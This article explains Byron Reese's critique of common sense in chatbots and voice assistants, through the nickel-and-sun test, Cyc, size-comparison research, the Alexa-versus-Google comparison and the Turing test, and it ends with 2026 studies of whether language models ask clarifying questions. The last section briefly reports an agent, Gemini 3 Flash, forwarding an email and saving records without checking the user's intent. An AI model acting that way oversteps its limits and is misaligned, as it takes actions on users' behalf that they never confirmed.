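# Byron Reese on the lack of common sense in narrow AI and voice assistants

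## Who is Byron Reese, and what did he mean by narrow and general AI?

Byron Reese is an American technology entrepreneur and author who ran the research firm Gigaom and hosted a podcast about artificial intelligence. Between 2017 and 2020 he publicized simple questions that chatbots (programs that converse by text) and voice assistants (programs that answer spoken questions, such as Amazon's Alexa) got wrong. One was whether a nickel is bigger than the sun. Reese took the wrong answers as evidence that the AI of the day lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge people use without being told, and was nowhere near the humanlike machines of the movies. His argument depends on a distinction between two meanings of "AI", and it takes up a worry about common sense that AI researchers had held since the 1950s.

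### Gigaom, the podcast and the book

Reese moved to Silicon Valley in the 1990s, after university, and founded several technology companies. He was chief executive and publisher of Gigaom, which sells research on new technology to business leaders. Gigaom also published Voices in AI, a podcast in which Reese interviewed one guest per episode for about an hour. The series ran to more than 100 episodes, the last in January 2021. Guests on the episode list that accompanies *Episode 78* include the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the Google researchers who in 2017 introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

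Reese often opened by asking what artificial intelligence is. UMBC's *CSEE Professor Marie desJardins interviewed for Voices in AI podcast* quotes him telling desJardins, a computer scientist, that there is no consensus definition. She answered that AI means getting computers to do things we would consider intelligent if people did them. She added that what counts as AI keeps changing, because a feat stops looking intelligent once computers can do it.

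He also asked his guests whether anyone could ever build a general intelligence. Nearly all of them thought so, though his count of the doubters varied. In an extract from his book, Reese (2018) recalled six or seven doubters among seventy or so guests. By 2020 he put them at about 5 percent of more than a hundred. In a later interview, Squirro's *The Fourth Age*, he said three in a hundred and sided with the three.

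Simon & Schuster published Reese's book *The Fourth Age: Smart Robots, Conscious Computers, and the Future of Humanity* in 2018. Evans, in *Byron Reese, "The Fourth Age"*, summarizes its thesis as the claim that technology has reshaped humanity only three times, through fire (which led to language), agriculture (which led to cities), and the wheel and writing (which led to the nation state), and that AI and robotics are about to do so again. Reese told Squirro that it is really a philosophy book about AI. He had noticed that well-informed people disagreed wildly about where AI was heading, and he told Wiltz (2018), in *Who's Afraid of General AI?*, that this was because of differences in what they believe rather than in what they know.

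### Two things with one name

Reese thought some of the disagreement was just confusion over words. In *The Fourth Age*, a March 2020 interview on the podcast This Anthro Life, he compared "AI" to the word "pool", which can mean a game on a billiard table or a place to swim. The two meanings are unrelated, and someone who knew neither would be lost if a speaker switched between them without warning.

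Reese uses "narrow AI" to mean a program that does one specific thing. He gave playing chess and identifying spam as examples in his December 2018 essay *The Case Against a General AI in 2019*. The term also covers very simple devices. A host of This Anthro Life brought up an example from Reese's writing, a lawn sprinkler that comes on when a sensor detects a change in moisture.

Most of what companies bought as AI in those years was machine learning, in which engineers have a program find patterns in data instead of writing its rules by hand. Reese described it in deliberately plain terms as taking data about the past, looking for patterns in it, and using them to make projections about the future. For a spam filter, the data are old messages that people have labeled as spam or not spam. Training picks out the words and senders that tend to go with each label, and the finished filter can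 only use them to score new messages.

Reese uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI as versatile as a human, one that is creative and can teach itself any new skill. None existed when he wrote, so he used fictional examples, C-3PO from *Star Wars* and Commander Data from *Star Trek*.

Reese told This Anthro Life that there is "probably not a link" between narrow and general AI. If he is right, a better spam filter is no evidence that Commander Data is any closer. Most of his guests at least partly agreed. He told Wiltz that when he asked them whether the techniques of the day could produce an AGI, most said no, and that more work on narrow AI would only produce better narrow AI. He also believed that hardly anyone was trying to build general AI. He put the number of institutions at twenty, but admitted he was making that number up.

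The distinction between narrow AI and AGI explains why headlines of the time seemed to contradict each other. Claims that AI was already here and would take people's jobs were about narrow AI, while claims that it was 500 years away or might end humanity were about AGI.

Reese's distinction between narrow and general AI has no name for a program that does thousands of different things, many of them well, but still falls short of a person in some respects. This gap hardly mattered in 2018, but it matters now because large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, fall into it. Their basic training has a single narrow objective, to predict what comes next in a text, and it finds patterns in past data just as Reese described. Yet the same model can translate, write software and prove theorems. This makes his comparison with "pool" look weaker, since getting better at billiards doesn't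 bring anyone closer to swimming, while training on a narrow objective has produced much broader abilities.

Reese called himself a "techno optimist" on This Anthro Life and told Wiltz that AI "effectively makes everybody smarter". He wrote in the December 2018 essay that if all advances in AI stopped at once, it would still take decades to apply what people already knew.

### The Turing test

If AGI means matching a person in every area, someone has to decide when a machine has done it. The best-known proposal comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with something more definite. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then says which is which based only on their replies. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing predicted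 that by 2000, 30 percent of judges would fail to pick out the machine after five minutes, as the writer Brian Christian recounted on Radiolab (2018).

The University of Reading ran a test on roughly these terms at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. One of the 30 judges described the format in Communications of the ACM as five sessions of five minutes each, with two conversations side by side on the screen. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges, and the organizers announced that it had passed. Its programmers had presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which provided an excuse for its poor English and gaps in knowledge.

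Episodes like this damaged the Turing test's reputation. Axios' *AI looks beyond the Turing test* (2018) reported that some leading figures in the field wanted to broaden how AI is tested. In *The Turing Test is About UX, not Intelligence*, Huszar argued that tricking a human observer is itself a narrow task, with a clear objective that engineers can optimize for. If so, a chatbot could pass the test and still be narrow AI in Reese's sense.

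Reese said on This Anthro Life that the test was "often maligned", but he thought a computer would be very interesting if people could chat with it and not tell it from a person. In his view, passing would still leave open whether the machine understood what it was typing or only mimicked someone who did. He took the prospect of such a machine seriously enough to ask, in a one-minute broadcast for Gigaom, whether chatbots should always announce that they are chatbots and whether they should have human names.

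Reese's own practice offers a better defense of the test than he spelled out. Huszar's complaint is strong against a short chat with a character built to excuse mistakes, but weaker when the judge can ask anything, since the programmers cannot prepare for every question. Reese wrote in December 2018 that no candidate he had met got past his first question, about the nickel and the sun.

Language models have since passed the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations when it had instructions to play a particular kind of person. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objected that fooling many ordinary people is not the same as fooling a trained judge. That may be so, but Turing set a lower standard, since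 his forecast was about an average interrogator.

### Common sense before Reese

Reese's opening question was an awkward test because it takes no expertise. In a 2019 episode of Voices in AI, he called common sense the biggest problem in AI and said that the systems could not do the most basic things a child can do. His guest was Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had by then spent 35 years on that problem. Lenat's *Computers versus Common Sense* describes common sense as "the millions of pieces of general knowledge we all share". Examples include knowing that large things do not fit into smaller things and that causes do not come after their effects.

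Such facts are hard to program partly because nobody writes them down. A medical textbook describes the symptoms of meningitis at length but doesn't mention that cars cannot catch it. Lenat told Reese about diagnostic programs from the 1970s that could rival experts at identifying which kind of meningitis a patient had. Given a description of a rusted-out old car, such a program would name the kind of meningitis the car probably had. AI researchers call this brittleness, meaning that a program performs well within the expected range of cases but produces nonsense just outside it.

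Asking people what they know is only a partial remedy. Lenat recalled that a colleague, William Woods, had people explain how they understood speech and then built a program on their explanations, but the program failed completely. Lenat concluded that people have no real access to how they understand speech and had made up rationalizations. He thought introspection worked much better for expert skills that people learn slowly and deliberately, which partly explains why AI had programs for meningitis before it had any for everyday things like nickels.

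John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed a program called the advice taker in a 1959 paper, *Programs with Common Sense*. It would store knowledge as sentences in formal logic and reach conclusions by deduction, so users could improve it by adding a sentence instead of rewriting the program. In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The premises are that the desk and the car are both at home, that one can walk from place to place within the home, and that one can drive from the home to the airport. It follows that the man should walk to the car and drive. The deduction is easy, but the premises omit fuel, keys, and whether somebody else has taken the car, and it is hard to see where a complete list would end.

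Lenat tried to write the list anyway. His project, Cyc, began in 1984 at a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. He estimated that covering tens of millions of general principles would take a few thousand person-years. He told Reese that Cyc could handle questions such as "Can a can cancan?" Its dictionary links the word "can" to several concepts, and the program picks one for each place in the sentence: being able to, a tin container, and a French dance. It then looks up its rules about dancing, which include that a dancer needs legs and, in effect, a brain. A tin can has neither, so the program answers no, and anyone can read its reasoning step by step.

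Cyc could not process unrestricted English, and Lenat acknowledged that his staff sometimes had to translate a question into its logical language first. He told Reese in 2019 that the work was nearing completion. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would begin to learn by reading on its own once it had enough common sense, but that never happened, even though it grew to some 30 million statements at a cost of around $200 million.

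Lenat gave Reese another example, which can also be used as a test: "Fred couldn't put the gift in the suitcase because it was too big." Any reader takes "it" to mean the gift. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know that an object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the container.

Researchers call a pair of sentences like this a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who published an early example in 1972. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using a collection of them in place of the Turing test. A program can't answer a Winograd schema by changing the subject or posing as a character, as Goostman did, and random guessing gets only half of the answers right. By 2019, the year Lenat and Reese spoke, language models with extra training on such sentences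 were getting more than 90 percent of them right, without anyone having given them a rule about suitcases. Accidental word associations in the sentences may have helped.

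## What happened when Reese asked chatbots whether a nickel or the sun is bigger?

Reese's question, like the sentence about the gift and the suitcase, depends on knowing how big ordinary things are, but it tests that knowledge directly. In the December 2018 essay, Reese worded it as "What is bigger, a nickel or the sun?" and said that any four-year-old could answer it, but no Turing test candidate he had met could. He was predicting, correctly, that no AI would pass the test in 2019.

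By March 2020 he had softened the claim. He told This Anthro Life that "up until recently" he had never found a program that could answer, which suggests that at least one had by then, though he didn't name it. He then explained the failure as if it were still typical, and ended with "That's where we're at."

### Two round things

According to Reese, the program first finds that nickel is a metal, then that a nickel is also a coin. Because the coin and the sun are both round, the program treats them as probably the same.

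The question is difficult because "nickel" can mean a chemical element or a five-cent coin. A collection of facts can easily mix them up, since the coin contains some of the metal. Gray (2010), in *Nickel US Nickel coin*, lists the coin as 75 percent copper and only 25 percent nickel, with a size of 0.8 inches, or about 2 centimeters. A program that interprets "nickel" as the metal can't compare its size with the sun's, because a metal has no particular size. The word "a" suggests the coin, since people normally use "a nickel" only for the coin.

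The program then has to look up or infer the size of each object and compare the two. The sun is about 1.4 million kilometers across, more than 60 billion times as wide as the coin, so a program could be wrong about one of the sizes by a factor of a million and still answer correctly. Shape is irrelevant to the comparison, but on Reese's account, the program goes wrong by using roundness, a property it has stored, instead of size.

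Reese was guessing at the mechanism, though, and many chatbots of 2018 probably didn't compare properties at all. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) contains the answers that eleven named chatbots gave to the same 20 questions that July for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition. Each answer was scored out of two points. None of the questions compared sizes, but many of the wrong answers seem to come from matching a single word. Asked about the third angle of a triangle, the chatbot Mitsuku replied that Earth is the third planet. Another, Mary, was asked to consent to having the conversation recorded and produced a passage about where to buy Converse sneakers.

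None of the eleven chatbots worked out that the triangle's third angle was 60 degrees. Eight correctly counted the letters in "abracadabra", a task a programmer can easily write a routine for.

The same transcripts show why Reese's question was a good one to open with. The top scorer, Tutor, got 27 out of a possible 40 points, many of them for politely saying it didn't know. It received full marks for replying that it wasn't sure who said "I have a dream", presumably because a person might not know either. That kind of evasion doesn't work with Reese's question, because anyone who claimed not to know whether a nickel or the sun is bigger would sound less human.

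### The orange and the moon

Reese's own trials are weak evidence about the state of AI. He didn't name the chatbots, say how many he tried or publish a log. He also didn't report their replies. "The nickel" would be a factual error about size, while a change of subject would only show that the program had failed to process the question.

His claim is still believable, because someone else ran nearly the same test ten years earlier and did name the systems. The programmer of the chatbot Chip Vivant was preparing to enter the 2008 Loebner Prize. The previous year's screening questions had included whether a grape or a grapefruit is larger. *My Loebner Prize Contest 2008 Reflections*, the programmer's account, lists five rival chatbots that could not handle basic questions such as whether an orange is bigger than the moon: ALICE, Jabberwacky, Jeeney, Ultra HAL and Alan. OpenCyc, the public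 version of Lenat's Cyc, could not answer that question either, despite containing millions of statements.

The programmer searched the internet for a list of the relative sizes of objects but found none, and three subcontractors failed to produce one. The programmer then compiled the list with a spouse's help, which allowed Chip Vivant to say whether an orange was larger than the moon. It still did not reach the finals. People who talked to it asked about its favorite sport and color, and it often answered ordinary remarks with "I don't know" or claimed to have memorized things that it then could not recall.

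This is a problem for using the nickel question to measure general intelligence. A program that was otherwise easily confused could get a question of this kind right with just a handwritten list. So one correct answer shows very little, and a wrong one may only show that nobody had supplied the sizes. Reese's question matters because there are countless others like it, too many for anyone to list. A researcher has to ask a lot of them to find out how a program does overall.

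### Comparing sizes by the hundred

Two groups of researchers had done this before Reese wrote his essay. In *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?*, Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2016) observed that most AI systems of the time ignored the sizes of objects. They blamed the lack of a comprehensive source of sizes, a problem the programmer of Chip Vivant had also encountered. Sizes were hard to learn from text because hardly anybody writes that a car is bigger than an orange. Earlier programs that searched the web for the size of a car returned figures that were too small, because people state the sizes of toy cars more often.

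Their method therefore combined text with photographs. From text it took absolute sizes, using search patterns such as "[object] is * [unit] tall". From photographs on the website Flickr it took relative sizes. Software drew a box around each of two objects in a picture and estimated how far away each one was. If the boxes have areas A₁ and A₂ and the objects are at distances d₁ and d₂, the estimated ratio of their sizes is

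r = (A₁/A₂) × (d₁/d₂)²

The second factor corrects for distance. If a window and a cat fill boxes of equal area but the window is twice as far away, the window is really four times as large.

Most pairs of objects rarely appear in the same picture, so the researchers linked only those that people often photograph together, and the program compared other pairs through chains of these links. For example, it could compare a sofa with a tree through a cat, which appears in pictures with both. The researchers also required several separate routes between any two objects to reduce the effect of one bad measurement.

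Sizes also vary within a category, so the program represented each kind of object by a range of sizes. It modeled the logarithm of the size as a bell curve, which rules out negative sizes and makes an apple of twice the typical size as likely as one of half the typical size. The program then searched for the curves that made the combined measurements from text and pictures as probable as possible.

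The method was right on 83.5 percent of about 500 comparisons, against 63.4 percent for a competing method that used only text. Guessing would get about half right. The method might well have done poorly on Reese's question, at least from pictures, because the sun can look as small as a coin in a photograph and the software that estimated distance was trained on data from the Kinect, a sensor made for indoor use. Text would have been more useful here than usual, since reference works give the diameters of both the sun and the coin.

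In *Verb Physics*, Forbes and Choi (2017) tried to infer physical facts, such as relative size, from text alone. People tend to leave obvious facts unsaid, a habit Forbes and Choi call reporting bias. They proposed that these facts still affect which verbs people use. For example, "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is bigger than Tyler. Likewise, if x threw y, then x is probably larger and heavier than y, and y is moving faster.

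The inference works in both directions. If people are known to be larger than basketballs, and many sentences describe people throwing basketballs, that is some evidence that throwers are generally larger than what they throw. A program can then apply this pattern to other things that people throw. Forbes and Choi linked thousands of such comparisons in one network, entered the correct answers for a small share of them, and had the program infer the most probable answers for the rest. Learning about verbs and objects together gave better results than learning about each separately.

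They took the correct answers from paid volunteers online, who compared 3,656 pairs of objects by size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed. At least two out of three people agreed about size for 95 percent of the pairs, but all three agreed for only 59 percent. Many everyday comparisons are less clear-cut than they sound, though the one Reese chose was extremely easy.

Both papers support Reese's observation that AI systems of the period often lacked knowledge that any child has. They give less support to his conclusion, because fairly simple statistical methods recovered a good part of that knowledge from web pages and photographs without anyone first having to build something like Commander Data.

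### The toaster and the pencil

A few months after Reese's 2020 interview, OpenAI began giving outsiders access to GPT-3, a large language model. The internet text it was trained on included the kind of indirect clues that Forbes and Choi had set out to collect verb by verb, although nobody had designed the model to compare objects.

Kevin Lacker, a software engineer and one of the first users of GPT-3, wanted to know how close it was to passing a Turing test. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker (2020) started each session with five sample questions and answers on subjects such as presidents and baseball, to establish the format, and then typed in new questions. GPT-3 did well on many that the Loebner chatbots would have gotten wrong. It gave sensible reasons why a dog might be in a bad mood, and answered that animals don't have three legs because they would fall over.

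Lacker then asked GPT-3 five questions about which of two things was heavier. It correctly said that an elephant and a toaster are each heavier than a mouse, that a can of soda is heavier than a paper clip, and that a car is heavier than a football player. But it also said that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Lacker's explanation was that probably no web page compares the weights of toasters and pencils, and that people pick up such knowledge only indirectly.

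That is reporting bias again, but it can't be the whole explanation. Probably no web page compares the weights of a mouse and a toaster either, and GPT-3 got that one right. Five questions are also very few. Someone flipping a coin would get at least four right almost one time in five. The advantage of Lacker's test over Reese's is that others can check its questions, answers and setup.

GPT-3 had more trouble with nonsense questions. It answered that a foot has two eyes, the sun has one, and it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked if it understood the questions, it said it did. He advised Turing test judges to include some nonsense questions and see whether the replies are what a person would say.

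Some of this was due to the setup. All five of Lacker's sample questions were sensible ones with definite answers, so a program that continues text in the same style will give a definite answer to anything. As Lacker pointed out, another user, Nick Cammarata, had already shown that different sample text could get GPT-3 to handle nonsense questions. The first answers were therefore a poor guide to what the model could do, and any test that consists of typing in one question and noting the reply has the same problem. The older chatbots had little or no hidden ability of this kind, because rewording a question could not bring out sizes that were not in the program.

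The experiment in which GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test was much more careful. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran two randomized, preregistered studies with separate groups of participants. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, so guessing would pick the machine half the time. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 from Meta, and ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that Reese had discussed in his essay.

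Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, significantly more often than they picked the actual people. The figure should be read with the model's instructions in mind, because it was told to behave like a person and not simply to be correct. Even so, Reese had expected his first question to reveal whether he was talking to a machine in this kind of conversation.

People still disagree about how much the result shows. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes three views. Some people take passing the test as a sign of intelligence, some accept that language models have passed but deny that the models are intelligent, and others deny that the models have passed.

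Today's chatbots correctly answer both the nickel question and the one about the toaster and the pencil. A judge trying to tell a chatbot from a person might do better with hard questions than with easy ones. In 2020, Lacker noticed that GPT-3 already seemed better than people at obscure trivia, such as whom the chess player Capablanca defeated to become world champion.

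## Why did Alexa and Google Assistant give Reese different answers?

Reese had an Amazon Echo and a Google Home on his desk and noticed that they often answered the same factual question differently. In June 2017, his Gigaom article *Amazon's Alexa vs. Google's Assistant* listed 18 questions and ten reasons for the differences. Because he named the assistants and published their replies, other people can check this test more easily than the one about the nickel. He thought each reason revealed an inherent limitation of the AI of the time. Some of the reasons concern what words mean, which is a matter of common sense, but others involve old data or a badly chosen web page.

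### Where the answers came from

A voice assistant of 2017 turned speech into text, matched the text to a kind of question it could handle, looked up an answer and read it aloud. Alexa and Google Assistant differed mainly in where they looked. According to *Amazon’s Alexa vs. Google’s Assistant*, Alexa took many of its answers from Evi, a database of facts that Amazon bought in 2012 and that held hundreds of millions of answers. Google Assistant often just read out the snippet, a short extract from a web page that Google displays above its search results. *Google Home Outsmarts Amazon Alexa in 3,000 Question Quiz* (Pullen, 2017) explained that Google also had its own database of facts, the Knowledge Graph, which it had spent five years building from its search results.

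Using the web let Google Assistant answer far more types of question, as a reviewer for Search Engine Land also found when comparing the two speakers, but nobody checks the snippets individually. Reese thought a curated knowledge base might be more accurate, but it answers fewer questions and its facts go out of date.

He saw both effects when he asked how many countries there are in the world. Alexa answered that there were 192 UN-recognized countries, which had been wrong for almost six years, since South Sudan joined the United Nations in July 2011. Google Assistant cited the website Infoplease and answered 196, which was the 193 UN members plus the Vatican, Taiwan and Palestine.

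### The year and the flag

When Reese asked how many seconds are in a year, Google Assistant said that a calendar year has 31,536,000 and Alexa said 31,557,000. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the two answers correspond to years of different lengths:

365 × 86,400 = 31,536,000

365.24 × 86,400 = 31,556,736, or about 31,557,000

Both answers were right. The longer year is the solar year, the time it takes for the seasons to repeat. It exceeds 365 days by almost six hours, which is why the calendar needs leap years.

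Reese also asked who designed the American flag. Alexa named Robert Heft, who designed the current version with fifty stars. Google Assistant said that, according to popular legend, Betsy Ross made the first one.

Reese argued that a person might well have asked whether he meant the calendar year or the solar year, and the original flag or today's. He said the devices were "nowhere near that sophisticated" and called this a variant of the common sense problem.

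Most people probably would not ask, though. Someone working out the seconds in a year would probably just multiply by 365, and many Americans would say "Betsy Ross" without thinking of any other flag. But people can notice the other meaning when it matters, for example if an astronomer is asking.

An assistant can also answer and state its assumption. Google Assistant did this when it specified a calendar year, and Alexa did something similar when it named the fastest "non-human animal". Reese gave Google some credit for its wording, but he later wrote that these systems had no way to show users what they meant by a word. That claim was too strong, even if Google and Amazon employees had written the phrases in advance.

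Reese told the story again on This Anthro Life in 2020, with hours instead of seconds and ten questions instead of 18. The 2017 article is the better record, because in the 2020 transcript he gives the length of the year as 364 or 364.24 days and calls the flag's designer Robert Peck. Some of these mistakes may be the transcriber's, since the transcript also has "ubiquitous" where Reese must have said "ambiguous".

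In 2020 Reese went further, saying that the AI can't ask which flag someone means because it doesn't understand the input. This doesn't follow. A programmer could have written a rule that made Alexa reply "Calendar or solar?" whenever it heard the question about seconds, without making Alexa understand any more than before. And a program that never asks may just have no function for asking.

### Sorting the ten cases

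The table gives one question from each of Reese's ten cases. It lists the most likely causes, which are not always the ones Reese emphasized.

| Question | Alexa | Google Assistant | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds in a year | 31,557,000 | 31,536,000 | "Year" has two meanings |
| Countries in the world | 192 | 196 | Old data, different definitions |
| Fastest animal | Peregrine falcon | Cheetah, lion, wildebeest and others | Poor search result |
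| Countries, without "in the world" | 193 | Not reported | Alexa treated a rewording as a new question |
| Weight of a photon | Zero | It must weigh something | "Weigh" has two meanings |
| Temperature in Austin | 71 degrees | 75 degrees | Different weather services |
| Nearest star | The sun | Proxima Centauri | Unclear whether the sun counts |
| Whether eggs are healthy | All eggs are | They are full of nutrients | Unsupported entry in Evi |
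| Inventor of the light bulb | Six people | Three people | "Invented" has several meanings |
| Rhyme for "orange" | Blorenge, a Welsh hill | Sporange, a rare word | Unknown |

The evidence about common sense comes from the questions whose answers depend on meaning. Reese was especially bothered that Alexa gave contradictory answers about the number of countries. Old data was part of the problem, since Evi evidently had both an old figure and a new one, but any person would have recognized that he was asking the same question twice.

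Reese used the photon question to show that short answers don't suit complicated subjects, and the answer also depends on what "weigh" means. A photon has no mass at rest, but it has energy and gravity bends its path.

Reese found his best example almost by accident. Alexa correctly named the sun as the nearest star, but he could find no way to get it to name Proxima Centauri, the next nearest. When he asked for the closest star to the sun, Alexa told him that Mercury was the closest planet, at an average distance of 57.9 kilometers. The distance is actually 57.9 million kilometers, which Alexa said when he asked for it directly. Leaving out "million" is a trivial error in a database, but a person reading the answer aloud would notice that a planet can't be 57.9 kilometers from the sun. This example is much closer to the nickel question than the example of the two kinds of year is.

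The other failures are weak evidence of a lack of common sense. Alexa got its weather from AccuWeather and Google from weather.com, and two people checking those services would also have disagreed. For the population of Austin, Alexa gave an outdated figure of 913,000. Google gave an even older one, 885,400, but said it was from 2013. Google's list of fast animals had the peregrine falcon in tenth place, but the speaker read out only the first few.

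Google's answer about the causes of the Civil War stopped in the middle of a sentence because the snippet did. Its answer on time travel began halfway through an argument, and a few weeks later Google Assistant had no answer to that question. A person wouldn't read out half a sentence and stop, but a longer snippet would have fixed this without the program understanding any more.

The egg question is harder to classify. Alexa had no answer when Reese asked whether milk, cheese, sugar or jogging was healthy, yet it told him that "all eggs are healthy". He wondered if that included python eggs and Cadbury eggs. The immediate cause was a bad entry in Evi, which linked to a Wikipedia article that made no such claim. But a person would also have known not to say "all".

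Reese loved both devices and used them every day, and he warned that an article about only their mistakes could wrongly suggest that they were bad. He was certain that this new kind of product would get substantially better, and he thought the devices' other features were much further along than their question answering. The main lesson he drew was how hard AI is.

### Larger tests and a harsher critic

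Reese picked questions on which the devices disagreed, so we can't infer from his article how often they were wrong. In 2017 the digital agency 360i asked both assistants about 3,000 questions and found Google's six times as likely to answer correctly. Taken literally, this means Alexa got at most a sixth of them right, since Google's score can't exceed 100 percent. As Pullen pointed out, 360i didn't report how many of the questions were general knowledge and how many were personal requests.

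Alexa did much better in other tests. The investment firm Loup Ventures asked the same 800 questions in two successive years. Alexa improved from 61 to 80 percent and Google Assistant from 86 to 93 percent, according to Digital Trends' *The results are in*. In USA Today's 2018 test of 150 questions, Google scored 80 percent and Alexa 78. Results depend heavily on the choice of questions and the scoring. USA Today counted any complete spoken answer from Google or Alexa as a success, so Alexa would have received credit for saying that all eggs are healthy.

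Alexa's gain of 19 points in a year fits Reese's prediction of rapid improvement, but it doesn't show that Alexa got better at noticing ambiguity. Questions with two right answers are awkward to score, so test writers have a reason to leave them out.

Boris Katz of MIT, whose own work had contributed to these products, was a harsher critic than Reese. In the 1980s he built START, a system that answered questions in ordinary English, and its ideas later helped IBM's Watson win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed*, Katz told Knight (2019) that he was proud to see assistants in everybody's pocket but also almost embarrassed, because the programs were "so incredibly stupid".

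Reese had mostly described failures, while Katz objected to the statistical methods behind them. Katz said these methods are very good at finding regularities, and that people say the same things so often that a program can seem intelligent just by reproducing them. He gave an example about a book and a box, much like Lenat's gift and suitcase, and thought that getting it right required an understanding of the world that machines of the day lacked. He wanted researchers to learn from how babies see and touch things before they learn language.

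Knight also asked Katz about a new OpenAI language model trained on 8 million web pages. Katz found its output impressive but wasn't sure what we could learn from it. The companies later rebuilt their assistants with much larger models of that type, without first needing to make them learn the way babies do.

### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, and later that year Google began replacing Google Assistant on its speakers with Gemini for Home. In both, a large language model interprets each request in light of the conversation so far. It then either writes an answer or calls another program, such as a weather service or the software that controls the lights. The exact wording of a request now matters much less than it did when Reese asked about the number of countries.

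Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, explained that Alexa+ is now free for Amazon Prime members, who can use it on Echo devices, tablets, the web and a phone app. Hood (2026), in *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*, listed more natural conversation as one of its advantages.

Simple household commands have been more of a problem. Martin Thalberg had used Alexa for years to switch lights, set timers and play the radio, but he turned Alexa+ off after a week. He complained in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) that Amazon had made Alexa smarter but spoiled the things that used to work.

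Google had similar trouble. *Google Home Speaker Review* (Doud, 2026) describes its new speaker as solid and dependable but slow. Gemini for Home still had problems in October 2026, when Google released a large update, described in *Gemini acting funny?* (Diaz, 2026). *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that by late November common commands ran faster, Google had fixed bugs that affected follow-up commands and stopping music, and some users were starting to like the assistant more.

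These individual impressions and news reports don't show how often either assistant fails. They suggest that the strengths Reese saw in 2017 have reversed, and that the assistants are now better at conversation than at routine tasks. A plausible reason is that the old software ran the same routine every time it recognized "turn off the lights", but a language model has to interpret the request first, which takes time, and it may interpret the same request differently each time.

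Google is also adding sources for web answers to its smart displays. Reese had written that citations and dates help a bit when good sources disagree.

### Do language models ask what people mean?

Language models have information about both kinds of year and both flags. Several groups of researchers have tested whether the models also respond with a clarifying question when a person could mean either one.

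Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, used questions much like Reese's, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. They gave 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified roughly 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When simply given a question, they nearly always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for only about 5 percent of ambiguous questions.

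The models may have been worse at detecting ambiguity than this suggests. Many labeled clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that labeled every question ambiguous would have identified all the ambiguous ones. The instructions also called for an answer, which may have made the models less likely to respond with a question.

Su and Cardie attribute the behavior to training, which rewards responses that people rate as helpful. They also found that models asked questions even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. That could matter for a home assistant that searches the web before it replies.

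The same models can behave very differently when the setup invites questions. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, gave each model an ambiguous question and up to five turns to find out what a simulated user meant. They scored the whole conversation as

R = U − C − P

where U is 1 if the model settles on the intended meaning and 0 if it doesn't, C is a cost for the length of what the model writes, and P is a penalty for things like irrelevant or redundant questions. The cost and the penalty matter because an assistant that always asked would be very annoying. One model, K2-Think V2, found the right meaning 74 percent of the time but used about four turns to do it, and its score was far below zero.

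GPT-4.1, which had hardly ever asked for clarification in the other experiment, averaged 1.2 turns in this one and found the intended meaning in 79 percent of conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 84 percent. Reese described the devices as nowhere near asking a sensible question back. That is no longer true of the models behind them, although they often don't ask unless something prompts them to.

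The simulated user in these conversations was cooperative. When the user instead gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed almost twice as many turns, and its success rate fell from 71 to 67 percent. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), most models did reasonably well on the first turn but much worse on the second and third, and they tended to ask too few questions as the dialogue went on.

A misunderstanding does more harm when the program acts on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information and let them ask the user questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average around halfway through the work, when they could already have done much of it wrong.

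Some wrong guesses are harmless. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 interpreted an instruction to "finalize" something as saving it rather than sending it, the safer choice. In another, Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email and saved a chart record without checking what the user wanted.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kinds of missing information most reduce AI agents' performance. They wrote versions of 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the background information or the rules were vague or absent, and ran five recent models on them, including GPT-5.6 Sol. An unclear goal cut the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask questions and the experiment gave them no reply. Unclear rules hardly affected completion but cut the share of runs that followed the rules by 73 percentage points.

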